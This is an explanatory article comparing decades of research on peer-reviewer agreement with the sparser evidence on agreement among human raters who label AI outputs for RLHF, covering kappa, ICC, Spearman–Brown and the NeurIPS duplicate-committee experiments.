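# What peer review research says about tired and hurried raters of AI outputs

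## How do peer review and preference labelling work, and how alike are they?

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a journal publishes it, a conference accepts it or a funding agency pays for it. In preference labelling, a much newer practice, AI companies pay people, known as raters, to compare answers from a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The companies then use the comparisons to train the model towards answers that people prefer. Reviewers and raters both often work fast or have a long queue ahead of them. Researchers have studied peer review for decades, while there is very little public research on how tiredness and hurry affect preference labels. Peer review research is therefore a natural place to look for clues, but how far its findings apply to raters depends on how similar the two jobs are.

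### A manuscript and a grant application

When a biologist sends a manuscript to a journal, an editor reads it first and may reject it without sending it for review. Otherwise the editor invites researchers from the same field to review it, usually two or three, and may have to ask several more before enough agree. Each reviewer reads the manuscript alone, writes a report on its strengths and faults, and recommends acceptance, revision or rejection. The editor weighs the reports and decides. If the editor doesn't reject the manuscript, they usually ask for revisions, and the same reviewers may then read it again.

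*What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (Kuznetsov, Afzal and colleagues, 2024) describes how large AI conferences usually review papers. Three to five reviewers read each paper, and each reviewer handles three to six papers. The reviewers write short essays with scores, the authors reply, and the reviewers discuss the paper among themselves. A meta-reviewer with 10 to 20 papers to handle then sums up the case, and two to four program chairs make the final decisions. Several people therefore have a chance to catch a careless review.

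A grant application goes to a panel. Two or three members read it closely and bring written critiques and provisional scores to a meeting. They present the application, the others ask questions, and then the whole panel scores it, including members who have read little more than the summary. The agency averages the scores and uses them to decide which projects get money.

Reviewers and raters cannot look up the right answer. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a 2026 survey of 52 published experiments, Boudreau points out that this is true even for finished manuscripts. Reviewers seldom rerun an analysis, and nobody can yet observe a result's importance or long-run influence, so reviewers are making predictions. Boudreau concludes that peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at finely ranking good work.

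### From a pair of outputs to a trained model

A rater starts with a prompt, which is whatever a user typed, and two or more replies to it. For *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) obtained the instructions for an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors work with real ChatGPT conversations. The contractor reads the prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of generated replies. Other projects ask for less. In the course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert shows interfaces that range from a thumbs-up button to an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. He notes that in practice almost everyone trains on the same simple record, the preference label, which shows only which output was chosen and which was rejected.

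Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these labels to train a language model. Raters compare outputs, and if several raters judged the same pair, the company combines their answers. It then trains a second model, called a reward model, to score outputs by predicting which ones raters would choose. The language model writes large numbers of new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards whatever scores well. In an early success, OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), models trained this way wrote better summaries than models ten times larger that had only learned from examples. Some newer methods, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains, skip the reward model and train on the labels directly, but mistakes in the labels still matter.

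Raters supply choices, and the reward model has to produce scores. The link between them is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. If output A has score $r_A$ and output B has score $r_B$, then

$$P(\text{rater prefers A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. For a gap of 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so the rater should pick A roughly three times in four. A gap of 3 gives a probability of 0.95.

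Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. Say the current gap between A and B is 1. A new label favouring A widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, because the model already gave that choice a probability of 0.73, while a label favouring B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. The gap settles at 1 if raters choose A 73% of the time, because the two effects then balance. A label that contradicts the current scores therefore moves them about 2.7 times as far as one that agrees with them, so it takes two or three good labels to undo a careless one.

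### How much of the training still depends on people

Early RLHF relied mainly on human comparisons, but by 2026 developers also had cheaper sources of feedback. Where a program can check the answer, as with a maths problem or code that must pass tests, they reward correct answers directly. *RubricHub* (2026) notes that this method needs a clear ground truth, which open-ended tasks lack. For those tasks developers increasingly write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the typical set-up, in which a language model judges each criterion and the results add up to a single reward. AI feedback can also replace human comparisons, which reduces the cost of annotation, according to *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026).

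AI developers still use human raters. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision wherever automatic checks fail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the company uses workers from outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, cites an internal document that puts the number of contractors on some OpenAI projects above ten thousand.

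Nobody outside the companies can tell what share of the training signal comes from these raters. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of the process. My best guess is that human labels matter most for tone, helpfulness and taste, where no program can check the answer. *JudgmentBench* lists systems that learn to generate rubrics from preference data, so a rater's mistake can also reach a model that was never trained on the label itself.

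Labelling platforms are also moving from generalist work to tasks that require field expertise or a postgraduate degree, according to Briefly's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*, a digest of a Business Insider report. Pay varies widely. For work in law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* for 4 December 2026 lists one platform advertising $300 an hour and another advertising $24. A generalist who spoke to Nieman Lab earned $17 to $20 an hour on most projects, working mainly in 30-minute blocks. Workers in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* estimate that their pay falls to about $4 to $7 an hour once they count unpaid time.

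### Two kinds of error, two measures of agreement

Random error differs from judge to judge. For example, one reviewer misses a flaw, another overrates a minor one, and a rater misreads the prompt. Averaging reduces this error. If a single judge's random error is typically one point, the average of four independent judges is typically off by half a point. Averaging does not reduce shared bias, which pushes many judges the same way. Shared bias doesn't affect the ranking when a panel marks every application one point too low, but it does when the panel marks down every unfashionable topic or when raters all favour the longer answer.

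Researchers often measure agreement on numerical scores with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items being judged. If differences between manuscripts contribute a variance of 1 and everything else contributes 2, the ICC of a single reviewer's score is 1/3. Averaging four reviewers' scores cuts the other variance from 2 to 0.5 and raises the ICC to 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

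For choices between categories the common measure is kappa, which corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they agree perfectly. Suppose two raters judge many pairs of outputs with a score gap of 1, shown in random left–right order, and each chooses independently as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Both pick the higher-scoring output in about 53% of pairs and both pick the other in about 7%, so they agree on 60.7%, compared with 50% for two people flipping coins. Kappa is therefore only about 0.21, even though neither rater is tired, rushed or careless, because the outputs in each pair are close in score.

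Both measures can be perfect even when raters ignore quality. For example, raters who always choose the longer answer agree perfectly and score a kappa of 1. Raters can also disagree for good reasons. Boudreau argues that specialists often differ because they know different things and notice different features of a paper, so treating all their disagreement as noise would throw away information. The same goes for two raters with different but reasonable tastes.

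### Load, time pressure and fatigue

The evidence is hard to interpret without distinguishing load, time pressure and fatigue, terms that people use almost interchangeably. Load is the number of items a person has to judge in a given period. Time pressure is a limit on the time available to judge one item. Fatigue is a decline in effort or accuracy caused by work already done.

A reviewer with six papers due in two months has a heavy workload but may feel fresh and unhurried with each one. A rater with a five-minute timer on the first task of the morning is under time pressure but not yet tired from the work. Eight hours later, with the timer off, the same rater may be exhausted. Real jobs mix workload, time pressure and fatigue, so if a study finds only that busy people make worse judgments, we can't tell which of the three is responsible. To isolate fatigue, a researcher would compare the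 same person early and late in a session, on equally difficult items with the same time limit.

Disengagement can look like any of them. One contractor told Cox about paying "zero attention" and choosing at random, or picking the worst output on purpose, which shorter shifts would not fix.

### Where the two jobs differ

As Kuznetsov and colleagues remark, parts of reviewing resemble annotation, the general name for labelling data. But reviewers and annotators work under very different conditions.

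| | Reviewer | Rater |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one item | A full paper or grant application | A prompt or conversation with two or more replies |
| Expertise | Researchers in or near the field, many of them junior at fast-growing conferences | Anything from generalists to doctors and lawyers |
| Pay | Usually none from journals and conferences; a modest fee from some funders | By the hour or by the task, at very uneven rates |
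| Items per day | Well under one on average | Often dozens; about 70 in six hours at an assumed five minutes each |
| Written justification | A report, usually with scores | Sometimes a critique, often only a click |
| Feedback | Other reports, the authors' reply, the final decision | Checks by other contractors or against known answers, often without explanation |
| Judges per item | Two or three at journals, three to five at AI conferences, a whole panel at many funders | Often one, sometimes two or more |
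| Correct answer | None at the time of review | None for taste; sometimes one for facts, maths and code |

Judging so many near-identical items should make raters more prone to fatigue. One Project Lily worker called the job "very rote" and complained that its rules kept changing and contradicting each other, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). The lack of a written justification probably matters even more. A reviewer who has skimmed a paper still has to write a page about it, and an editor can often see how thin that page is, whereas a rater's careless click looks the same as a careful one. If only one rater judges each pair, there may also be no second opinion to expose the carelessness.

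Raters also get less preparation than reviewers, who have years of training in their field. A writer for The Spinoff had seven or eight hours of onboarding as a rater, with long documents on how to rate replies for accuracy, style and safety. Feedback does little to make up the difference. Cox reports that contractors who check other contractors' work for signs of AI use have orders not to reveal what made them suspicious. That makes cheating harder to hide, but a rater who was just working fast learns nothing from the check.

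Other differences favour raters. A short item is easier to hold in mind than a forty-page application. Companies can also include gold items, which have a known correct answer, to catch a rater whose accuracy is falling, while editors have no manuscripts of known quality to use this way. Raters have less reason to rig the outcome, since they gain nothing if reply A beats reply B. Reviewers often compete with the authors they judge, and Kuznetsov and colleagues list deliberate downscoring of rivals among the problems of peer review. Pay could help or harm raters' work. An hourly wage pays for time that an unpaid reviewer has to find between other duties, but a fixed fee per task rewards speed.

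The evidence that choosing between two answers is easier than scoring one is weaker than the claim's popularity suggests. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate computer science course label 720 pairs of responses in both formats, with two people labelling each pair. Agreement between labellers was about the same in both formats.

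The largest difference is how the judgments are used. A decision on a manuscript may rest on three reports, so one reviewer having a bad day can get it rejected. A preference label is combined with thousands of others to train a reward model. The contractor who chose at random doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. That is a reasonable defence for scattered random choices, but not for a habit that tired raters share. If tired raters tend to pick the longer answer, hiring more of them won't remove the bias.

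## How often do peer reviewers agree with each other?

Two reviewers of the same manuscript agree only slightly more often than they would by chance. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average ICC of 0.34 for a single reviewer's rating, so only about a third of the variation in ratings came from differences between manuscripts. Where studies reported kappa, the average was 0.17. If each reviewer recommends acceptance for half of all manuscripts, a kappa of 0.17 means they agree about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

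Even 0.34 is probably too high, because larger studies found less agreement. Bornmann and colleagues fitted a trend in which the expected ICC falls from 0.40 for a study of 100 manuscripts to 0.34 for a study of 500. They suspect that small studies get published only when they report high agreement. When they gave large studies more weight, the average fell to 0.23. Natural scientists agreed with each other no more than social scientists did. Hiding authors' names from reviewers made no detectable difference either, though very few of the results came from journals that hid them.

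Reviewers can reasonably differ about a paper's importance, but that probably doesn't explain most of their disagreement. Most journals ask reviewers whether a paper is important and original as well as sound, while PLOS ONE asks them to judge only whether the science is valid. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) analysed the reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE and found that reliability was still only 0.19. This doesn't prove that validity is harder to judge than importance, because journals receive different mixes of manuscripts.

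### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice tested whether different reviewers would reach a different decision on the same paper. In 2014 the organisers split their reviewers at random into two committees and sent a tenth of the submissions to both. The committees reached opposite decisions on 43 (25.9%) of the 166 papers that completed the experiment (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*).

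Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe the larger repeat in 2021. The organisers duplicated 882 papers that were still under review when the first reports came in. They assigned each copy to a separate committee and told neither committee that a second copy existed. Each committee went through the full process of reviews, author replies, discussion and a recommendation by an area chair, the conference's name for a meta-reviewer. The two committees reached opposite decisions on 203 papers, or 23.0%. For 24 papers, the members of each committee agreed among themselves, but the two committees disagreed.

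The 23.0% figure includes 118 papers counted as agreements because their authors withdrew both copies after seeing the reviews. Huang (2026) calculates in *The Review Lottery* that the figure is 26.6% without them. On the other hand, some authors wrote a careful reply only to the more favourable set of reviews, which may have pushed the two decisions further apart.

To see whether NeurIPS is unusual, Huang used public scores from 2017 to 2025 from ICLR, another large machine learning conference. He used a statistical model to separate differences between papers from differences between reviewers, then simulated two committees for every paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the same method gave 21.9% when Huang checked it against the 26.6% from NeurIPS.

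### Why 23% is worse than it sounds

A 23% disagreement rate sounds like a 77% success rate. But the two NeurIPS committees accepted only 22.7% of the duplicated papers on average, and committees that reject most papers will agree on most papers whatever they do. Suppose both had ignored the papers and accepted 22.7% of them at random. They would disagree whenever one accepted a paper and the other rejected it, which happens with probability

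$$2 \times 0.227 \times 0.773 = 0.351$$

So the fair comparison for the 23.0% disagreement rate is the 35.1% expected by chance, not 100%. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than they would have by chance, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.35.

Most of their agreement was about what to reject. At least one committee accepted 302 of the papers, but both accepted only 99. There was a 50.6% chance that the other committee would have rejected an accepted paper, and a 14.9% chance that it would have accepted a rejected one.

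Raw agreement becomes more misleading as a verdict gets rarer. Reviewers could also flag papers for an ethics check. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. The committees still agreed on about 96% of all papers, because neither flagged most of them. Raters who look for rare safety violations can likewise have high raw agreement while mostly flagging different outputs.

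### Grant applications, and what happens when all of them are good

Cole, Cole and Simon ran a similar check on the US National Science Foundation in 1981, which Boudreau describes in detail. They took 150 proposals, of which the agency had funded half and rejected half, and collected about a dozen new reviews of each. The new average scores correlated with the original ratings at 0.60 to 0.66, and would have reversed the funding decision for 25–30% of the proposals. This reversal rate is similar to the NeurIPS one but reflects better agreement, because random decisions would reverse half of the outcomes when half of the proposals are funded. The rejected proposals were also near misses, which made the task harder.

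Individual grant reviewers agree with each other about as little as individual journal reviewers do. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, found ICCs between 0.18 and 0.29 in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, found an ICC of 0.26 in 23,414 ratings from the Austrian Science Fund. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* lists several values around 0.2, but also two studies with much higher agreement. One of them, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, covers an EU scheme in which groups of about three experts score each proposal and then meet to settle on a result. Its procedures and statistics differ enough from those of the other studies that the results are hard to compare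 directly.

The lowest result comes from a 2018 study by Pier and colleagues, which Boudreau also examines. In that study, 43 experienced reviewers wrote 83 reviews of 25 real applications to the US National Institutes of Health. The ICC for the overall score was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14, so the scores of two reviewers of the same application were no closer than those of two reviewers of different applications.

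All 25 projects eventually won funding, 16 at the first attempt and 9 after the applicants revised them, so the study contained no really weak work. When items are similar in quality, the ICC falls even if the judges are just as careful, so a low ICC here doesn't show that these reviewers couldn't tell good science from bad.

This effect can be large. In the earlier example, manuscripts contribute a variance of 1 and everything else contributes 2, so the ICC is 1/3. Suppose we keep only the best quarter of the manuscripts. If quality follows a bell curve, the variance among these manuscripts is only about 0.24, while everything else still contributes 2. The ICC drops to 0.24/2.24, or about 0.11, without any change in how the reviewers work.

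The Norwegian data show something similar. On a scale from 1 to 7, scores at the Foundation Dam were on average 0.54 points away from the mean for their application, compared with 1.00 at the Kavli Trust. Yet the Foundation Dam had the lower ICC, 0.18 against 0.26, because its scores varied only about half as much overall. Bornmann (2014), in *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review*, found low agreement even among experts rating published papers, but there too the experts were choosing papers to recommend, on a scale that ran only from "good" to "exceptional".

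### How many reviewers would be enough?

A formula called Spearman–Brown gives the reliability of an average for any number of reviewers. If one reviewer's ICC is $r$, averaging $k$ independent reviews divides the variance that doesn't come from the items by $k$, and the reliability of the average is

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With the meta-analysis figure of 0.34 for one reviewer, the average of three reviewers' ratings has a reliability of 1.02/1.68, or about 0.61. Reaching 0.80 takes eight reviewers, and reaching 0.90 takes 18. If the true figure for one reviewer is lower than 0.34, as the larger studies suggest, three reviewers are less reliable and the number needed to reach 0.80 or 0.90 rises quickly.

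| Source | What reviewers judged | One reviewer | Average of three | Reviewers needed to reach 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bornmann and colleagues | Journal manuscripts, main estimate | 0.34 | 0.61 | 8 |
| Bornmann and colleagues | Journal manuscripts, large studies weighted more | 0.23 | 0.47 | 14 |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Validity only, at PLOS ONE | 0.19 | 0.41 | 18 |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | Grant applications in Norway | 0.18–0.29 | 0.40–0.55 | 10–19 |
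| Huang | NeurIPS 2021 papers | 0.26–0.32 | 0.51–0.59 | 9–12 |

The NeurIPS row uses the formula in reverse, to estimate a single reviewer's reliability from the committees' average scores. Those averages correlated at 0.586, but each combined several reviews. Huang calculates that a single reviewer's reliability was only about 0.26 if there were four reviewers per committee, or 0.32 if there were three. The correlation was higher than 0.34 because of the averaging, not because NeurIPS reviewers agreed more than journal reviewers.

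The formula assumes that reviewers make their errors independently, which they often don't. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model to the 2014 scores and, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, attributed about half of the remaining variance to the paper and half to the individual reviewer's opinion. That split implies an $r$ of 0.5, so two committees of three should have correlated at 0.75. They correlated at 0.55, which implies an $r$ of about 0.29. A likely reason for the gap, which Huang discusses for ICLR, is that reviewers read each other's reports and adjust their scores before the scores become final, so members of a committee agree more than independent readers would.

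Spearman–Brown also counts shared bias as reliability. In an example from Cortes and Lawrence, two committees that accept papers based on their number of references would agree with each other and still be wrong.

### Error or honest difference?

Researchers dispute how much of this disagreement is a problem. Bornmann and colleagues think agreement needs to improve, but they cite two scholars who see it differently. John Bailar argued that too much agreement is a sign that the editor picked reviewers who are too similar. Liv Langfeldt argued that low agreement may show that a panel covers a wide range of views on what makes research valuable. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) likewise describes the differences between grant reviewers as often systematic, because reviewers weigh originality, feasibility and the applicant's record differently.

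Teplitskiy and colleagues found signs of such systematic differences even where reviewers judged only validity. Reviewers gave higher scores to authors who were closer to them in the co-authorship network. Favouritism doesn't fully explain this, because co-authors of an author's co-authors also gave higher scores than people further away, though neither group had much to gain. The researchers favour the explanation that scientists belong to schools of thought and find work from their own school more convincing. Such disagreement is harder to defend than disagreement about what to value, because if two schools disagree about whether the same experiment is valid, at least one of them is probably making a mistake.

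After the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and their supervisors the other committee's reviews of papers with split decisions, and got answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the respondent called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the respondent stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. The respondents were not neutral, because they were judging their own decisions. Some splits happened because one committee had found an incorrect proof or a very similar earlier paper that the other had missed. These were clear errors, but there is no count of them.

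Hesselberg and colleagues accept that some disagreement is healthy but argue that it has to stay within limits. They compare inconsistent review to a thermometer whose readings differ by 3 °C from one moment to the next, which nobody can rely on, however good the reason for the variation. This seems right from the applicant's side, because if there are a dozen defensible ways to judge a proposal and the agency happens to pick three people, the outcome depends on which three it picks.

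More careful reviewers, or more of them, can reduce disagreement caused by carelessness. But if reviewers disagree about values, somebody has to decide which values count. Cortes and Lawrence suggest separate scores for clarity, rigour, significance and originality, which a conference could then combine using agreed weights. They also warn against pursuing consistency for its own sake. If a review system is going to make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, so that the same kind of paper isn't wrongly rejected every time.

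### A better filter than a ranking

Boudreau's claim that peer review filters better than it ranks would explain why experts who seem competent can still disagree so much about strong applications. Some of the evidence usually offered for this claim is weaker than it looks. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of grant reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones. However, the fundable range was only 1.0 to 1.9, while the unfundable range was 2.0 to 5.0, so two reviewers could give a weak application very different scores and still both reject it. Their scores were further apart for the weaker applications.

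The NeurIPS percentages have the same problem. Accepted papers had a 50.6% chance of reversal and rejected papers had a 14.9% chance, but this gap comes entirely from the low acceptance rate, not from committees being better at spotting bad papers. Random committees would have reversed 77.3% of acceptances and 22.7% of rejections, so the real committees made about 35% fewer reversals than chance in both cases.

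A better test is to change the acceptance threshold. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked what would have happened if the conference had accepted only the papers that committees chose to highlight with talks. One committee picked 29 and the other 25, with only 3 in common, so disagreement was 8% below chance. When they lowered the threshold to accept about a third of papers, disagreement stayed 35% below chance. This supports Boudreau, although the choice of highlights also depends on which papers would interest a broad audience.

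Citation data support this. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence found no meaningful correlation between the scores of accepted papers and how often other researchers had cited them (0.05), but they found a weak correlation for the rejected papers they could trace (0.22). Accepted papers cover a narrower range of scores, which probably explains some of the difference.

Reviewers are also not very good at filtering out flawed work. In a 1998 experiment that Boudreau recounts, Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers at a medical journal a fake clinical trial with 10 planted major errors. The 203 reviewers who replied missed 68% of them. So the claim holds up best as a comparison, that reviewers are poor at finding faults and worse at ranking good work. Choosing between two competent replies from the same model, as a rater may have to do, is closer to ranking good work.

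### Where tiredness would show up

These agreement studies measured reviewers working under ordinary conditions and did not compare rested reviewers with tired ones. Some of the reviewers were surely tired, but the studies can't show how much of the disagreement, if any, was due to tiredness.

Hesselberg and colleagues divide noise into three kinds. Level noise comes from reviewers who are always harsh or always lenient. Pattern noise comes from lasting reactions to particular kinds of work, such as a reviewer who is hard on quantitative projects. Occasion noise is the difference between the scores that one person would give to the same application on different days, and tiredness would mostly affect this kind. In the Norwegian data, stable reviewer tendencies explained only 3.1% of the variation in how far scores were from the application's average. The largest share, 55.2%, remained unexplained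 after the model accounted for the application, the reviewer, the programme and the funder. That share could include the effects of tiredness, but it could also include a reviewer's firm opinion about one specific topic.

Submissions to NeurIPS rose more than fivefold between the two experiments without any visible increase in disagreement, and Huang found no robust trend at ICLR. But NeurIPS also recruited many more reviewers, so each person's workload may not have risen. The best hint about hurry comes from 2014, when late reviews were shorter, more generous and less confident. Cortes and Lawrence had too few papers to tell whether late reviews made the committees disagree more.

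To separate occasion noise from lasting opinion, researchers would have to ask the same person to judge the same item twice, ideally after they have forgotten the first time. This is much easier with a pair of chatbot replies than with a forty-page grant application.

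## How often do preference raters agree, with each other and with themselves?

Two people who compare the same pair of model outputs typically choose the same one 60–80% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. After a correction for chance, most of these agreement rates are higher than those for journal reviewers. This doesn't mean raters are better judges, because the tasks differ and the same rater often gives a different answer when shown the same pair again.

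### Agreement since 2020

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), one of the papers that made RLHF standard for language models, reports some of the early figures. Raters in this OpenAI project chose between two summaries of the same text. Two raters agreed 73% of the time, as did two OpenAI researchers. The researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, where both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% of the easiest, where one summary was human-written. When they discussed the comparisons with each other, agreement rose to about 95%.

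Agreement was similar among raters for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the raters who labelled the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group 77.3%. The separate group agreed more often even though it hadn't taken the screening test that the training raters had to pass. Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time, which *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes as poor. Anthropic had selected the workers mainly for the quality of their conversations with the model, not for their agreement with others.

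Agreement depends on the question as well as the raters. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety.

Some widely used datasets lack the repeated labels needed to calculate agreement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) lists one rater per prompt for both Anthropic's public dataset, which has 169,352 comparisons, and PRISM, in which 1,500 people rated conversations. The paper's own dataset includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each.

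Agreement has not clearly improved in recent papers. For *GDPval* (2025), experts compared pieces of work from their own occupation and spent an average of more than an hour on each comparison, yet they agreed only 71% of the time. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 samples. Agreement was lower in *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), where 468 crowdworkers scored 900 replies. One person's scores agreed with the average of the others' at an alpha of 0.32 (a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa).

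People can agree almost perfectly when they have a checklist of specific criteria, which preference raters don't have. Experts in *MKA* (2026) marked professional work as passing or failing criteria such as whether a computed value was correct or a required field was present, and they agreed 99.8% of the time.

### What 73% agreement means

On a balanced two-way choice, raters would agree on 50% of pairs by chance, so an agreement rate of $a$ gives a kappa of $2a - 1$. Agreement of 73% therefore gives a kappa of 0.46. Journal reviewers averaged 0.17, and the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 reached about 0.35.

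Turning agreement into accuracy takes two more assumptions: every pair has a right answer, and raters make their errors independently. If each rater is right with probability $q$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

With $a = 0.73$, the square root is about 0.68 and $q$ is about 0.84, so each rater would be wrong roughly one time in six.

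| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Kappa | Accuracy per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Raters with raters | 73% | 0.46 | 84% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Training raters with each other | 72.6% | 0.45 | 84% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Crowdworkers with researchers | 63% | 0.26 | 75% |
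| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, one overall preference | 61.65% | 0.23 | 74% |
| *GDPval* | Occupational experts | 71% | 0.42 | 82% |

The last two columns are conversions, not published results, and they assume every task is a balanced choice between two options. The Anthropic row also assumes that researchers make mistakes as often as crowdworkers. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' accuracy would be 63%.

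### What if the assumptions are wrong?

Raters' errors aren't independent if everyone struggles with the same pairs. Suppose 46% of pairs are so clear that every rater gets them right, and the other 54% are toss-ups. Two raters would agree on all the clear pairs and half of the toss-ups, which again gives 73%. But each rater would be right 73% of the time instead of 84%.

In a rough check, OpenAI's summary data fit the simple formula fairly well, unless raters and researchers shared a bias. When the company took the majority vote of three raters, agreement with its researchers rose from 72% to 77%. It should have risen to about 78% if raters and researchers were equally accurate and made independent errors. If every pair of summaries had been either obvious or a toss-up, voting would have made no difference.

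A shared bias, such as a habit of choosing the longer reply, would do much more damage. Raters who choose the longer reply 84% of the time also agree with each other 73% of the time, but if length has nothing to do with quality, they pick the better reply in only half of the pairs.

Raters may also disagree because there is no right answer. If 84% of people prefer a chatty reply and 16% prefer a terse one, two people chosen at random will agree 73% of the time, even though neither group has made a mistake. Adding raters would give a better estimate of how many people prefer each style, but the label would still record only the majority's preference.

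### Why a higher kappa isn't better judgment

Like the ICC, kappa depends on how different the items are. A rater may compare a good reply with a clearly bad one, while two reviewers of a manuscript have to judge it against papers they may not have seen. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), six trained raters picked the best of five summaries, some written by models and some by people, with an average kappa of 0.59.

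The same six people then switched to a new interface, where they ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked. Their kappa on the best summary fell to 0.46, then recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations. It isn't clear whether the less familiar tool or the harder task caused the drop.

Raw agreement also depends on how ties are counted. Dsouza and Kovatchev let raters answer that they had no preference. Two raters gave the same answer for 59% of pairs and avoided opposite answers for 81%. Both numbers overstate agreement because some of it is chance. Raters chose A 43% of the time, B 37% and neither 20%, so random answers in those proportions would match 36% of the time and avoid contradiction 68% of the time. The gap between the two measures is wider in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where people comparing research ideas gave the same answer 44% of the time and avoided opposite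 answers 90% of the time.

Researchers calculated some of the highest published kappas after removing much of the disagreement from their data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for more than 40,000 comparisons. The team collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded the pair if those three were still far apart. They also used a weighted kappa, which counts close but different labels as partial agreement. In the earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team added raters and kept the three most similar labels.

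Keeping only the three labels that agree most can produce perfect agreement among people who never read the outputs. If five people flip coins to choose between A and B, at least three coins must land on the same side, so the three labels we keep will always match. The effect is smaller with three or four labels and a finer scale, and Wang and colleagues also credit strict recruitment and quality control for the agreement they report. Still, their 0.89 measures agreement in the cleaned dataset, not how often two of their raters would agree.

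Language models agree with each other more than people do, at over 90% in *TaP*. Dsouza and Kovatchev saw the same pattern and warn that it may reflect shared biases and a lack of diversity. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) defend using agreement to judge label quality when there is no correct answer to check against. They argue that even a modest agreement score, such as 0.2 on a preference task, shows that raters share a signal. That seems right, but the signal could be a shared bias.

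### Do raters agree with themselves?

If 84% of people firmly prefer the chatty reply, each of them should choose it again when they rejudge the pair. If instead everyone makes independent random errors 16% of the time, a rater will match their own earlier choice about 73% of the time, which is no more often than they match another rater's.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the most direct recent test of whether raters agree with themselves, though it is a small one. People compared two replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, and one reply in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 cases (68%), with a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. They kept 74% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 59% of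 those they had called "slightly better", but with so few people that gap could be chance.

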